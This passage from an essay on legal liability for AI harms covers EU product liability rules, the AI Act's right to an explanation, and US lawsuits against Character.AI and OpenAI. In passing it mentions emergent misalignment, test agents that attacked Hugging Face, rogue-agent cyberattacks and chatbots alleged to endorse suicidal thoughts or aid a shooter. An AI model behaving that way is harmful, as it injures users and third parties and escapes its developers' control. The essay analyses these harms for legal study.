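The European Union has also changed the rules of proof. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The date was 9 December until a correction in May 2026.) The old rules still apply to earlier products.

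The new directive explicitly lists software as a product, which the 1985 directive did not. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, property damage or the loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The warfarin patient would qualify, but someone who lost money because of a chatbot's bad tax advice would not.

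A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. If one of Matthias's learning elevators injured someone, a court would therefore have to consider its learning when deciding whether it was defective.

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the product's release. They lose this defence if the defect came from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, provided the cause was within their control. A company that can send out updates counts as having control, so most chatbot companies would count.

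The patient still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a record of the conversation, the court must, at her request, order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, a requirement that a file of eight billion weights would probably not meet.

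If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the patient shows that the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent such an injury, or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury.

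A further presumption deals directly with opacity. The court must presume the defect or the causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and, even after disclosure, she faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

How much this helps will depend on the country's usual standard of proof. Where judges normally demand near certainty, showing that something is "likely" is much easier than proving it. But where a claimant already wins by showing that something is more likely than not, the two standards may be nearly the same.

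### When nobody could have found the defect

The directive keeps the development risk defence, which seems well suited to unpredictable systems. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

Whether the defence protects a chatbot company depends on what counts as the defect. Nobody could have discovered the particular answer about warfarin in advance, but ordinary testing could have revealed a tendency to make mistakes about drug combinations. It seems right to treat the tendency as the defect, because a court has to assess the safety of the product and the answer is only an example of what the product does. The test is also objective, so a company can't rely on its own failure to look. The harder cases are failures so rare that a developer might need millions of trials to see one. They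 could be discovered in principle, but perhaps not at a price any company would pay.

The relevant knowledge also includes what people learn while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A company might have been excused for emergent misalignment in 2024, but it would probably have lost the defence if it could still update the same model after researchers published findings on the problem in 2025.

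A company could also object that a chatbot's advice is information rather than part of a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a newspaper column that advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that, under the 1985 directive, the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble also states that information is not a product. The patient could reply that a newspaper only carries advice that a person wrote, whereas the chatbot's software is made to produce answers. That seems the better argument, but the courts have not yet settled the question.

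Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of all 27 countries by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve more had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven others, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

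National laws will differ on some relevant points. Countries may exclude the development risk defence under certain conditions. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier for claimants to use the presumption about technical complexity. Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this, since countries generally may not make its rules stricter or looser.

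### The proposal that Europe dropped

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who bring claims based on fault, partly by letting courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

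Recent incidents have exposed gaps left by the withdrawal. Hugging Face could not use the Product Liability Directive against OpenAI, because only individuals can claim under it. The directive also may not cover internal tests, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. OpenAI could try this defence, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran in an internal test. Victims of such tests have to rely on ordinary national law, under which they would usually have to prove fault.

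In October 2026, the European Parliament debated whether to bring the rules back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger and asked for a law that also covers development and testing. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its general law on AI.

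*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, who leads the European Commission's work on technology, has repeatedly said the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. But the Act mainly requires companies to reduce risks and lets authorities fine them if they don't. Fines may prevent future injuries, but they don't compensate people who have already been injured.

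### A right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation then has to provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

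The right was due to start on 2 August 2026, when authorities began enforcing the Act (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). But an amendment in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it is unclear how much people can demand under it before the new dates.

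The right to an explanation under Article 86 is also narrow. The warfarin patient couldn't use it because nobody made a decision about her. A person whose loan a bank refused could use it, but the Act's entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so a customer whose payment a model flagged as suspicious might get no explanation.

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, may help that customer. Since 2018, it has entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that a computer makes without human involvement. Scholars long disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that it did. The case concerned an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. The company that assessed her credit had to describe the procedure it actually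 used in terms she could understand, and a complex mathematical formula would not be enough.

US law has a similar rule for credit. Lenders must give refused applicants the specific main reasons for the refusal, and saying that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

All these rules require an explanation of a single output. A bank could comply by showing that a large unpaid balance led to the refusal, without explaining its model as a whole. This is easy with a simple model, but with a deep network the bank would need evidence that the stated reason affected the result.

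### Is a chatbot a product?

In the United States, the most important early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. She sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that they designed the chatbots to seem human and keep children engaged, and that the app lacked basic protections.

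On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would justify a lawsuit, so Conway made no finding about what caused the boy's death. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, she treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. This distinction may be hard to apply to a language model, because the same weights determine both how it behaves and what it expresses. For example, a missing age check is clearly part of the app's design, but a cruel sentence could count as design or expression.

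The defendants also argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbots' words. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press story republished by Middle Tennessee State University. She also let the claims against Google continue. Legal Newsline reports that she dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally caused emotional distress. In July 2025 the court refused to let the defendants appeal early (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026).

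Character.AI has since settled, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026), so no jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges can follow her ruling but don't have to.

The case also shows how secrecy can hurt a claimant. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that her lawyers had reviewed her son's last messages but she could not see them because the company called them trade secrets. This is her account, not a court's finding. Interpretability research would not have helped her, because the messages were ordinary text that the company withheld on legal grounds.

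Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In March 2026, a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the jury never considered the product liability claims, because the court had decided that social media platforms are not products. Lawyers who sue AI companies therefore often claim both negligence and product liability. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, alleges defective design and missing warnings under both strict product liability and negligence.

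### The suits against OpenAI

On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated a group of lawsuits, including *Raine*, as the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The group has twelve cases, according to the National Law Review. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing. The order covers only how the courts will handle the cases.

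In another procedural ruling in April, a federal judge refused to pause a case about a man who killed his mother and himself, because a parallel case in state court would not settle every claim (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Neither ruling means that OpenAI did anything wrong.

State governments have mostly taken a different approach. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming without basis that its products were safe. They also object to its description of ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". Iowa has a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. Texas then sued under its consumer protection laws, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman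 Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports.

Unpredictability could hurt the defendant in this kind of case. A company that cannot predict how its model will behave has a weak basis for telling parents that the model is safe. If OpenAI defended itself by arguing that its models are hard to predict, the states could ask why it left this out of its advertising.

### What OpenAI says it could not have known

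The clearest dispute about foreseeability concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and wounded six. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026. State authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the suspected gunman information relevant to the attack, according to *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026).

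Joshi's complaint alleges that OpenAI "should have realized" where the man's questions, taken together, were leading, according to LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). It also argues that ChatGPT should have had a way to alert someone that the police might need to investigate. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and did not encourage harm, according to KSL's *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for helping plan a school shooting*.

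In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss a suit over the shooting. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October, it asked for three such suits to be dismissed and argued that ChatGPT is not a product, "much less a defective one", as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* puts it. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports Joshi's reply that the right to free speech can't shield the company. No court has found either side right.

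OpenAI's September argument is about predicting a person, although most of the technical difficulty is in predicting a model. Even a perfectly transparent chatbot could have answered a question without revealing why the user asked it. Even if California law applied, AB 316 would not block the argument, because OpenAI is not claiming that ChatGPT acted autonomously.

The outcome may depend on how the court describes the harm. OpenAI could expect that a few of its hundreds of millions of users would ask for help with violence, and Joshi has said that it was "only a matter of time". But that knowledge supports a duty to build general protections more clearly than a duty to recognise a particular attacker. The most important evidence for the second duty would be the conversations. If each question looked harmless but together they revealed a plan, the court would have to decide whether a reasonable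 company would have had a system that read them together.

### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

On 30 September 2026, several US senators from both parties called for companies that make advanced AI models, and people who use them, to face civil and criminal liability when the models are misused. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent harms such as cyberattacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Stanciuc notes that Sam Altman has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Unpredictability would probably be a stronger defence against criminal charges than against civil claims, since serious crimes usually require intent, knowledge or recklessness. The defence would be much weaker if a company's staff had already seen warning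 signs.

For civil claims, legal scholars have long debated whether people who create risks should pay for harm only when they were careless. In 1980, the economist Steven Shavell showed that negligence rules can encourage people to take care without discouraging them from doing too much of a dangerous activity. Suppose a chatbot's medical advice earns its developer $3 million a year but causes $4 million of harm even after every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing and keeps offering the advice. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm and would lose $1 million a year, so it would have to make the advice safer or stop offering it.

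Strict liability may also suit unpredictable systems because it gives developers a reason to look for precautions that nobody has invented yet, for example by funding interpretability research. A claimant suing for negligence has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, but the best precaution for a poorly understood model may not exist yet. A strictly liable developer pays for all the harm its model causes, even if nobody can name such a precaution. The court also doesn't have to judge whether the developer tested enough, which is difficult when the developer knows far more than the judge.

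In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting. He also proposed higher damages in smaller cases that could have turned into disasters too large for any company to pay for, because the threat of damages it can't pay gives a company little extra reason to be careful.

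The main argument against strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose the medical advice also saves users $10 million a year by catching illnesses early, and the developer earns nothing from this. Society gains $9 million ($3 million plus $10 million, minus $4 million), yet the developer loses $1 million and would shut the service down. The developer could charge users more, but then some people who need the advice would go without it.

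Insurance is also hard to price, because insurers rely on past losses and there are few useful records for a new model whose failures may not resemble those of earlier ones. Large companies can cover their own losses, so the rule might mainly drive out small developers. Some critics expect litigation to do serious damage even under current law. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog about the Garcia ruling, describes one possible outcome in which plaintiffs' lawyers "overrun and extinguish the AI industry" and another in which early wins give plaintiffs false hope.

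Under strict liability, an injured person would still have to prove causation. A model's original developer, a company that adapts the model for pharmacies and a patient who ignores a printed warning may all contribute to the same injury. As more people become able to change how a model behaves, it becomes less obvious that the original developer should pay for everything.

The case for strict liability is strongest when the injured person was not using the system. Hugging Face got no benefit from OpenAI's test and had no say in how OpenAI ran it. If OpenAI had to pay for such damage even when it had not been careless, it would have to count that cost when deciding whether to run the test. The warfarin patient, by contrast, chose to use a service that may have helped her many times before. If the developer had to pay for every mistake, it might withdraw the service and leave her with no advice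 at all, so requiring her to prove a defect is easier to justify.
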